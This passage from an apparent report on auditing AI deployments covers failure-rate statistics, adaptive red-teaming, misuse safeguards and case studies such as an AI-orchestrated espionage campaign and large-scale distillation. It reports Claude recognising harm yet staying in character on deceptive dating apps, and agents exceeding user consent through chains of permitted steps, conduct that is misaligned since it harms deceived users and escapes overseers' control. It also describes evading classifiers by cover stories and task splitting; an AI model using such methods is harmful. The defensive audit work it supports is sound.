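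Two products can therefore be listed as covering the same technique even though their rules match different behaviour. Virkud and colleagues compared rules and launched no attacks, so their study didn't measure which product would catch more of them. It does show that an auditor can learn very little from a tick beside a technique. MITRE warns users not to assume that detecting one way of carrying out a technique is enough. A tick beside indirect prompt injection in ATLAS would be at least as hard to interpret, because an attacker can word the instruction in many ways.

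### Evidence that basic controls reduce attacks

Organisations with basic protections seem to suffer fewer successful attacks. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. According to the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* (2026), certified organisations made 92 percent fewer insurance claims. However, the news site The Record reports that only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations were certified at one count. The few that volunteer are probably more careful in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the scheme.

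*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared the security measures of real organisations with what happened to them. In one, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for instance by closing connections they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. Another linked six easy measures, including strong passwords, prompt updates and two-factor authentication, to a fall from 80 to 42 percent in the share of firms reporting attacks. Installing security updates quickly was consistently among the most effective measures.

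Most of these studies show only a correlation, and Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims data form part of the evidence. But their conclusions don't obviously serve an insurer's interests, since the measures they rank highest are routine work that a company's own staff can do. It also makes technical sense that these measures would help, because an attacker can't use a closed connection or a repaired flaw. So a company probably gains something from working through a basic checklist.

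The review also found that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. The clearest example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It cut the risk of a break-in by 99 percent in a study of Microsoft accounts, but had the weakest effect of 11 controls in an insurance study of whole organisations. Those organisations may have protected some accounts and forgotten others, or faced more capable attackers. A checklist that covers only whether a company uses multi-factor authentication would record the same answer for all of them. A similar checklist would have recorded a "yes" for Anthropic's misuse classifiers during the year in which they did not run on the feedback platforms.

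### What 300 clean trials show

One good test can be enough to verify a simple permission check. If the rules and settings stay the same, the gateway will refuse the same call again, so repeating the test 300 times adds almost nothing. Filters and models are less predictable because they react to small changes in wording, and a model can give different answers to the same input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) points out that rare failures can therefore appear sporadically, which makes them harder to find and hides the real risk.

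Suppose a filter fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it survives *n* attempts without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So a filter that lets through one attack in 100 still has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score in a test of 300. Statisticians often use 5 percent as the point at which they stop taking a possibility seriously. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives a convenient rule:

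*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent for 300 trials.

A low failure rate may offer little protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

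| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The last three columns use the highest failure rate consistent with the clean trials. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

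The calculation also works in reverse. If a company expects an attacker to make *k* attempts and wants the chance of any success to stay below a small number *r*, the failure rate per attempt has to be below about *r*/*k*. Showing this takes roughly 3*k*/*r* trials without a failure. For 1,000 attempts and a 5 percent limit on the overall chance of success, that is 60,000 trials. A program could run that many against a filter in a reasonable time, but people would find it hard to write 60,000 realistic attacks.

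Many tests of language models are far smaller. In Kodathala's test, a model could refuse each attack at most five times, and five refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. Fable 5 refused all 40 attempts across the eight attacks, which lowers the upper limit on its average failure rate to about 7 percent. The measured rate is also uncertain when a test records failures. The classifier in the hosted-model example missed 2 percent of 500 harmful requests, but its true failure rate could be as high as 3.4 percent.

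These limits assume that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a tester writes ten attacks and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the filter stops them all, the tester can truthfully report that it stopped 300 attacks out of 300. But if the filter's response depends mainly on the basic idea of the attack, the tester has learned about only ten attacks, and a clean result on ten independent trials allows a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

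### Attackers who learn

Even 300 independent trials tell the auditor only about attacks like the ones in the test. The failure rate of a test set is an average:

*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

Here *q*(*x*) is the share of the tests that use attack *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the defence fails against it. The tester chooses the *q* values. An attacker can ignore them and look for the attack with the largest *f*(*x*).

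Suppose a filter always fails on 1 percent of the wordings in a test set and never fails on the rest. An attacker who picks wordings at random needs 100 attempts, on average, to get through once. But the attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, so the next 100 attempts bring 100 successes instead of one. If the attacker posts the wording online, other people can use it without searching. The 63 percent in the table is therefore too optimistic for a company whose attackers can see whether an attempt worked.

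The same problem affects evidence about ordinary security. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) cites a 2015 study that took 200 software vulnerabilities from a public list and found that the scheme's controls fully dealt with 131. Woods and Seymour object that the researchers chose the vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that give the best return for their effort. Only about 5 percent of known vulnerabilities are ever used in a real attack, and the controls might do better or worse against those than against a random sample.

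Adaptive testing is meant to reproduce this behaviour by letting the tester change the attack in response to the defence. Maloyan found that adaptive prompt injections succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time against models that grade other models' answers, despite built-in safeguards.

Fixed test sets are still useful. A company can run the same 1,000 attacks on every new version to see whether an update has broken something. Two auditors who use the same set and count failures in the same way should get similar results. But developers can adjust a filter until it passes those 1,000 attacks without making it much harder to beat. Suppose version A of a filter fails on 20 of the attacks and version B on two, but a skilled tester needs four hours to get past A and five to get past B. B fails a tenth as often on the fixed test, but it would delay a determined attacker only slightly longer.

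A single successful attack in an adaptive test proves that the defence can fail, and the tester can show exactly how. If no attack succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the defence may be strong, the tester may be inexperienced or time may have run out. An auditor should therefore report how hard the testers tried. This is less necessary for a fixed test, because readers can see every attack it includes.

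Auditors can use both a fixed test set and adaptive testers. They can add each attack that an adaptive tester discovers to the fixed set, then use it to check whether later versions have fixed the weakness. Passing the larger set still doesn't show whether the next adaptive tester would succeed.

### SI-4, SI-7 and AC-3

Control catalogues don't ask for any of this information. An auditor who maps threats to controls may record only a code, as in a table in which Maloyan matches 17 threats to language models with controls from NIST's SP 800-53. For jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model breaks its own safety rules, the table lists three examples:

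- SI-4, system monitoring
- SI-7, integrity of software, firmware and information
- AC-3, access enforcement

A company could meet all three and still have a model that anyone can jailbreak. To meet SI-7, it might compare a fingerprint of the weights with a trusted record. The fingerprint would match, because a jailbreak doesn't alter the weights. To meet AC-3, the company might check that each user has permission to send requests. The person attempting the jailbreak may have a valid account, so this check would pass too.

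SI-4 is more relevant, since a monitor could recognise a jailbreak and raise an alarm. But one company's monitor might catch 99 percent of jailbreaks, with staff reading the alarms within 15 minutes, while another's catches 40 percent and staff read the alarms once a week. Both companies have system monitoring, so an auditor could mark SI-4 as satisfied for both unless the written requirement includes a detection rate and a time limit for reading alarms.

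The entry for prompt injection is somewhat better. Besides access enforcement, it lists input validation (SI-10) and least privilege (AC-6), which limits the damage even if a filter fails. Input validation has the same weakness as monitoring, because you can't tell from the code how many injected instructions get past the filter.

Maloyan's table offers these controls only as examples and leaves the choice to a risk assessment, and the rest of the thesis measures how often attacks succeed. The codes are a reasonable way to assign work within a company, because the security team can see from them that jailbreaking is partly a monitoring problem and decide who should deal with it. But they don't work well for reporting audit results, because the reader can't tell a good mechanism from a bad one.

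### A graded checklist item

If a mechanism works only some of the time, its checklist item should record at least the failure rate, the effort an attacker needed, the test date and the model version, instead of a tick. The following example uses invented figures for the item on hidden instructions in the hosted-model checklist.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Instructions hidden in data, document store to inference server |
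| Mechanism | A filter on retrieved documents |
| Failure rate in a fixed test | 3 of 600 separately written documents (0.5%), with an upper limit of 1.3% |
| False alarms | 12 of 1,000 ordinary documents (1.2%) |
| Attacker effort in an adaptive test | Two testers with a customer's access needed 11 hours, and their document then worked in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Test date | 1 December 2026 |
| Version | The exact model, filter, settings and connected tools |
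| Pass mark, fixed in advance | A failure rate of no more than 1% |
| Result of the fixed test | Undecided |

The result is undecided because the observed rate of 0.5 percent is below the pass mark but the true rate could be above it. If the testers ran more trials, planting 1,800 documents, and nine got through, the observed rate would be the same, but its upper limit would fall to about 0.9 percent and the filter would pass. An auditor should record a failure only when the test gives good reason to think the true rate is above the mark. With an ordinary checklist, the auditor would have to call this filter either working or broken, and neither would be accurate.

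The adaptive result gives the company a better idea of which attackers the filter would deter. Two skilled people working 11 hours each would cost $4,400 at $200 an hour. The filter would probably deter somebody who hoped to steal $500 but not somebody who hoped to steal $100,000. A company whose agent can move that much money also needs a firm permission check on payments, even if the filter does well on the fixed test. RAND's five security levels rest on a similar idea.

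The auditor should also describe what access and help the testers had. Eleven hours with an ordinary customer's account is a different result from 11 hours with a copy of the filter and advice from the people who built it. The number of attempts matters too. If the testers needed 5,000 attempts and the company blocks an account after 50 suspicious ones, a real attacker would need about 100 accounts.

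Recording more than the model's name guards against configuration drift. The test date matters even if the deployment doesn't change, because attackers learn new methods. A filter that took 11 hours to beat in December could take ten minutes in March if someone has since published a way to beat it.

The entry should include the false alarm rate because a company can always lower the failure rate by blocking more. A filter that rejected every document would block every hidden instruction but make the agent useless. The auditor should measure both rates with the same settings. Otherwise, the company could use a strict setting for the attacks and a lenient one for the ordinary documents.

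Someone outside the company should choose at least part of the test. If the developers know all 600 documents, they can train the filter to recognise them. The auditor could keep half of the documents secret, replace some of those each year, and use the other half to compare successive versions. The test needs little more than access to the deployment, so even a short AAL-1 audit could include it, while weeks of adaptive testing would suit a longer audit.

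Grading could also discourage companies from measuring anything. Stevens and colleagues found two places in the payment-card standard where auditors make extra checks only if a company already uses a certain protection. A company could avoid those checks, and the risk of failing them, by not using the protection. Similarly, a company that reports a 0.5 percent failure rate for its filter may look worse to a customer than a competitor that reports only "SI-10: satisfied". Auditors can reduce this problem by requiring the same entries from everyone and writing "not measured" where a company has no figure. The customer can then see that the competitor has offered no evidence that its filter works.

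Most of the 199 items in the hosted-model checklist need a much shorter entry than this. For message replay at the gateway, for example, the auditor can record a pass or a failure with the date and the settings. The longer entry is for the items on harmful help and hidden instructions. There are 17 of these before the auditor removes the ones that make no sense.

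## Can misuse by authorised users be put on a checklist?

Eight of those 17 items concern harmful help from the model. The auditor had to add them because security lists mostly describe harm done to a system, such as the theft of model weights from the company that owns them, rather than misuse, where someone uses the system to do harm. A fraudster who has a model write letters to pensioners does no damage to the model, its data or the computers it runs on.

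The NIST overlays protect information and users, so they would do little to protect the pensioners, who don't use the system. Chu's survey leaves out misuse by people, though it covers agents that exploit software flaws by themselves. These limits are reasonable for a control catalogue and a survey, but an auditor who builds a checklist from either will get almost no misuse items.

### Ordinary requests from valid accounts

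Honest and dishonest users can make the same request, so a misuse item often has no right answer for a tester to look up. Anthropic met this problem when researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or poisons. Its biological classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, because classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent.

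The harm may also occur where the company can't see it. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that advertised itself as fully human. At least 25,000 real people talked to them. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the payments were visible from inside any exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

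A user with a valid key has already passed most of the checks that ordinary security relies on, even if the key is stolen. One extortion group used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes unauthorised access, where an intruder breaks in, from unauthorised use, such as a customer jailbreaking a model.

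### Seven mechanisms and their tests

Companies can act against misuse at several points, from the moment someone registers to the days after a ban.

The first control is account vetting, in which the company confirms who is opening an account. Banks call this "know your customer". Testers can try to register with invented names and prepaid cards, and record how many accounts they get and how much time and money each one takes. They can't lawfully use stolen identities, as criminals do, so an expert has to estimate how much those would help an attacker. A confirmed name also doesn't show who is using the account. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

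A company can also restrict its models' riskiest abilities to approved customers. Anthropic does this for some security work that both attackers and defenders do, through its Cyber Verification Program, as Guru, Moix and Klein explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). If a company withholds a whole model, testers can run an ordinary permission check by requesting the model from an unapproved account, which should get an error. If it withholds only a subject, such as toxin design, a classifier must first recognise requests about that subject. Testers can also submit false applications for approval and count how many succeed, but they can't predict how an approved customer will behave later.

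Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers can count the refusals. NIST warns that such models often comply when somebody rewords the request or adds text to it, so testers should use adaptive testing as well. A refusal count also records a vague answer and a complete set of instructions as the same failure. Testers can correct this by grading each answer on how much it would help a criminal. They usually can't find out whether the criminal would have succeeded, because trying out the answer would be dangerous or illegal.

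A classifier's measured error rates depend on correctly labelled test requests. Suppose two qualified biologists label 100 borderline requests and disagree about 20. Whatever the classifier does with each of those 20, one of the biologists will think it is wrong. An auditor should therefore report how often the labellers disagreed. A low error rate on obviously harmful requests is much weaker evidence that the classifier works than the same rate on borderline ones.

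Some misuse shows up only when a company compares accounts, for example by their payment details, timing or wording. Testers can stage a harmless campaign across many accounts and measure how many requests get through before an alarm goes off. But they can't work out what share of real campaigns the company catches, because nobody knows how many it has missed.

To test a ban, the auditor checks that a blocked key stops working everywhere, including on cloud platforms that offer the same model. It is more useful to measure how long the banned testers take to regain access. But a few testers with a handful of spare accounts poorly simulate an organisation that keeps thousands of accounts in reserve.

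NIST suggests drills for urgent cases of misuse, and response time is easy to measure in a drill. An observer plants signs of misuse and times each stage until the harmful use stops. The drill covers only the kinds of misuse that its planners thought of, and it can't show whether a response time of, say, four hours is fast enough, because that depends on how quickly the harm happens.

### Guidance from NIST and the UK

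NIST's misuse guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns the companies that first develop a model. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and NIST still listed it as a draft in October 2026. It has seven objectives for a company:

1. Identify potential misuse.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access.
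4. Measure the risk of each deployment.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the company does all this.

Only the third is mainly a matter of ordinary security. The most useful idea for a checklist comes under the first, where NIST asks companies to write threat profiles. Each profile describes a harmful task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow.

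The profile gives a tester something specific to test, as the component did in the 2014 method. "Harmful help, inference server" gives little detail. "A lone criminal has the model write messages that trick bank customers into revealing passwords" suggests who should play the attacker, what to ask for and what would count as success. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a state would use it differently.

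NIST also advises that testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. If they attempt a substitute for the real harm, it should be at least as easy to achieve, so that if they fail, the real harm is probably out of reach too. NIST recommends leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release. It admits that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions.

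The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a shorter, five-step process. A company states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review it, and it supplies a template of questions. The guidance covers safeguards inside the system, such as refusals, safeguards that keep dangerous people from getting access, and the maintenance needed to keep both effective. It does not cover model theft.

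In the first step, a company might turn the rule "users may not carry out cyber attacks" into a requirement that its safeguards prevent them from doing so. No finite test can prove that nobody will ever succeed, so the Institute sees value in making the requirement easier to test by naming the attackers and the assumptions. A company could promise that a novice working alone would need at least 100 hours to succeed. However, companies derive these requirements from their own policies, and NIST refers to each organisation's tolerance for risk, so neither guide gives the auditor an independent pass mark.

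### A misuse safety case with numbers

A company could instead work out a pass mark from the amount of harm it is willing to risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. It assumes that the model could give dangerous help without safeguards. If the model couldn't, the developer could rely on what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case, and the safeguards would matter much less.

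The developer claims that its protected assistant does not raise expected harm above a stated limit. The attackers in this case are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Contractors and bounty hunters then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each tester's results form a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

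Real bans would constantly interrupt these tests, so the developer lets the testers continue, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds time to their score. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how much time to add.

In normal use, the developer retrains its safeguards against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in that time, but Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice would benefit from at most three answers a day. In the tests, the developer therefore retrains them after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

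The next stage converts the testers' time into an estimate of harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

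Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up the attacker's time:

pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q)

The subscripts stand for the safeguarded and unprotected assistants, *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 30 days to make 90. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then.

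The following figures are invented, and assume that the safeguards double the time needed throughout.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.4% | 3% | 1% |
| 120 days | 10% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.28% | 2.1% | 0.72% |

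With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant would add 0.182 expected successes a year and the protected one 0.044, so the safeguards would remove about three quarters of the added risk.

The red team, however, has measured only *E*(*r*). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, people's patience and, with help from tests of the model's abilities, the chances of success. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the protected assistant would add 0.44 successes, more than the unprotected one added with ten, although the red team's results would be the same. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and its inputs highly uncertain. It still has an advantage over a ticked box, because an auditor can see which number to dispute.

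The model also provides a deadline for repairs. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak, which gets the AI to answer any request, suddenly appeared. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to use the answers.

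They assume the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. That seems optimistic, since a free and well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. They acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for one set of requests to represent.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A month would have been far too long in a case that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

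The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts.

The hosted-model checklist has an item that pairs the threat of harmful help with the classifier. The classifier would probably have passed a test that used a fixed set of openly malicious requests, since the operators needed a cover story to get past it. Testers who used the same cover story and small tasks would probably have got past it too. But honest security firms make similar requests, and a classifier that blocked them all would have failed its other test, which checks for false alarms.

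Restricted access is a better mechanism for this threat. An auditor could have asked whether an unverified account could use Claude to break into a dummy network. Anthropic describes no restriction of this kind in its account of the campaign, so the auditor would probably have recorded the mechanism as missing. By June 2026 the company was automatically blocking some prohibited requests on its most capable models and sending riskier work with legitimate uses through the verification programme.

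A checklist item on monitoring would have needed a time limit. In one sequence that Anthropic documents, Claude worked for one to four hours, from scanning the target to exploring its internal network, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. A monitor that took a day to raise the alarm would have left time for at least five such sequences in a row. Anthropic doesn't give the campaign's starting date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. But the monitoring would probably have failed a limit of a few hours, because some of the break-ins succeeded.

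A checklist built from MITRE's ATT&CK would have contained the espionage group's individual steps but missed its unusual use of AI. Guru and colleagues identified the ATT&CK techniques used by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group received the highest possible risk score but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because an AI agent ran most of the attack by itself, and the version of ATT&CK used in the study had no entry for that. The risk score is Anthropic's own, and the sample includes only accounts that it caught, but the comparison is still a good reason not to judge users by how many techniques they use.

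### Copying a model through false accounts

Espionage can succeed with one break-in, but a single answer is almost useless to someone who wants to copy a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and made the attributions itself, but it bases them on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

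Threat lists cover this kind of misuse. ATLAS includes extracting a model through its API, and NIST mentions extraction attacks under unauthorised access, although the people copying the model use the same interface as everyone else. In the hosted-model checklist, the items for this misuse pair model copying with the gateway and the account service. An auditor could have tested these items in several ways, though the likely results are inferred from how the campaigns went.

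| Test | Likely result in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| One account exceeds its volume limit | Blocked |
| Many accounts with shared payment details send versions of one prompt | Detected |
| Thousands of accounts with separate details mix copying with ordinary requests | Missed until millions of exchanges had gone through |
| Someone reuses a banned account's key | Blocked |
| A banned customer returns through other accounts | Not blocked |

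DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to them. MiniMax collected more than 13 million. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In one case, a reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Each prompt could look harmless, so an auditor would have learned very little from testing the classifier with single prompts.

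Banning accounts did not stop the organisations behind them. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In its September report, Anthropic gave a total of over 151 million for May to July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 860 per account, a volume that a busy customer's software could also produce.

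The harm from copying grows with volume, so an auditor could set a pass mark more easily than for espionage. It might be a maximum number of exchanges that well-funded testers can collect in a month before the company cuts them off. Anthropic's research found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the maximum would have to be well below their totals. At its peak, Alibaba would have exceeded a limit of a million exchanges a month in less than a day.

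## Do separate checks cover combined actions and later changes?

Copying a model takes many thousands of requests, and each one can pass every check. An agent with tools can also do harm through steps that each pass, and it can do so in just a few. Suppose an accounts agent is allowed to read invoices, read mail, look up suppliers, write to a folder it shares with a supplier, and send email. A permission table has one item for each of these five actions, and all five pass. But the agent chooses the order, so it can carry out 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different three-step sequences, and no single item covers any of them. The clerk's agent in the earlier 60-item table had 12 permitted actions, which make 1,728 three-step sequences.

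The 199-item checklist for a hosted model has nine items, one for each data flow, that cover permitted actions that cause harm when combined. Each item does little more than name the problem, so the auditor still has to decide which sequences of actions to try.

Most of the 125 sequences are harmless. If only the invoices are confidential, and data can leave only through the shared folder or email, 24 of the sequences read an invoice and later send something out. A rule that stops the agent from sending anything out after it reads an invoice covers all 24. The same rule works for the nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps. So an auditor can deal with combinations without listing them, as long as somebody can describe what makes them dangerous and a mechanism blocks whatever fits that description.

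### Tools that are safe only apart

Most flaws in real agents seem to arise from combinations of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when an agent used several tools. Testers who tried each tool alone could have found at most the other 63, or 17 percent.

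Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose checking an agent's tools as a set. Each tool carries a written policy that records how sensitive its data is, whether that data may leave the organisation, and which parts of the network the tool may run in. Before a session starts, a program combines the policies of all the tools the agent requests and keeps the strictest value of each entry. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the rules but never loosen them. During the session, the program also tracks the most sensitive data the agent has handled, and ends the session if the next call would break a rule.

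Checking tools two at a time would not be enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so an auditor who tested every pair would approve a combination that the policies forbid.

This protection rules out many combinations. The trial used 32 tools governed by 16 policies, and those policies make 120 pairs and 560 groups of three. In the strict mode, the program refused 79.2 percent of the pairs and 95.5 percent of the groups of three. In a looser mode, which lets a tool handle data above its own level if the output keeps the higher label, it refused 42.5 percent of the pairs and 60.5 percent of the groups of three. These figures measure how strict the rules are, but not how many of the refused combinations an honest user would have needed or how many attacks the rules would stop.

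A rule that follows the data can be more selective. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that has one tool to query a database and another to update a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system allows either tool alone but blocks a query followed by an update, because records could leak. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches permissions to each piece of data. When an agent combines or rewrites data, the result can lose permissions but can't gain any. An auditor could test this by having an agent read a labelled record, paraphrase it, mix it with public text and try to post the result.

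### Harm that appears only across two runs

Some violations can't be found by examining any single run of an agent. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday when Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own because the user is free at that time. But an outsider who knew the pattern could infer from the day offered what kind of appointment the user has on Monday.

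To state the rule, let *c* and *c*′ be two calendars, *D*(*c*) the free and busy times in the first, and *y*(*c*) what the assistant offers. The assistant keeps the secret if

*D*(*c*) = *D*(*c*′) ⇒ *y*(*c*) = *y*(*c*′)

If two calendars have the same free times, the assistant has to make the same offer for both. A single run can't break this rule, because a violation consists of two runs with the same free times but different offers. Pandey and colleagues use this to prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. A monitor could prevent them by blocking every message after the assistant has read the calendar, but then the assistant couldn't schedule anything.

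Nine language models approved almost all of the steps when they judged each one separately, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

The proof covers a narrow class of harm. Pandey and colleagues sort combined failures into eight classes, and a monitor with enough information about a single run can cover seven of them, though for one of the seven it will also raise some false alarms. In one experiment, an agent built on an openly available model went beyond what its user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, through a series of permitted steps. A guard that checked only whether the steps matched the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the steps in combination eliminated the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure they tested.

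An auditor can test for the remaining class by running the assistant on two calendars that differ only in the secret. Because a model's answers vary, each calendar needs many runs. If the assistant offered Tuesday in 45 of 50 runs with one calendar and 20 of 50 with the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

### A check at one layer and an attack at another

A check can also miss an attack because it reads the wrong part of the system. Chu proves that a defence at one of the survey's seven layers has no power to detect an attack confined to another. For a defence *d* and an attack *a* at different layers,

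Pr(*d* raises an alarm | *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alarm | no attack)

If an attack changes nothing that a defence reads, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack, so it raises alarms equally often. For example, a filter that reads only the user's messages can't detect an instruction planted in the agent's memory.

Chu assumes that the defence reads only its own layer, that the attack leaves every other layer unchanged, and that the layers don't overlap. The assumption about the attack is the weakest. In Chu's refund example, the planted instruction stays in memory for six weeks, but the harm comes when the agent asks a tool to pay out $2,000. By then the attack has changed what the tool layer receives. A rule that a person must approve refunds above $500 could stop the payment even if nobody found the instruction. Any attack that does harm through a tool has to reach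 that tool, so Chu's theorem applies to it only until then.

Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often span several layers and that the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also excludes defences that read more than one layer. The remaining claim is close to a truism, but auditors can still use it. They could record in each checklist item what the mechanism reads, then look for parts of the deployment that no mechanism reads. They would then no longer mistake a passed test of a message filter for evidence about memory.

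Having a defence at every layer wouldn't settle the matter either, because each step of the refund attack looks routine on its own.

### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system so far to a repaired version of the 2014 method. The system works in six steps and tests routes through an agent instead of pairing one threat with one component.

1. A program reads the agent's source code and settings and draws a graph. The nodes are components, such as functions, tools and memory, and the lines show which component calls another or passes data to it.
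2. It attaches possible weaknesses to the components. Some come from public databases of known flaws, and others from ten search routines based on OWASP's list of risks for agents.
3. It adds the agent's defences, such as permission checks and requests for human approval.
4. It finds paths from places where outsiders can supply text to operations that could do damage, and removes duplicates.
5. A language model writes a test for each path and builds it into a realistic task of up to five turns, because an agent may perform some operations only in the middle of a task.
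6. The program runs the test with the agent's defences switched on and checks whether the agent broke a security rule. Experts then review the findings.

The graph includes the defences that the 2014 definitions left out, and each path records an order of events. Lv and colleagues tried the system on five widely used open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Components with a possible weakness | Paths | Weak components per path | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Minutes |
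|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 2.5 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 1.0 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 3.8 | 12 | 52 |
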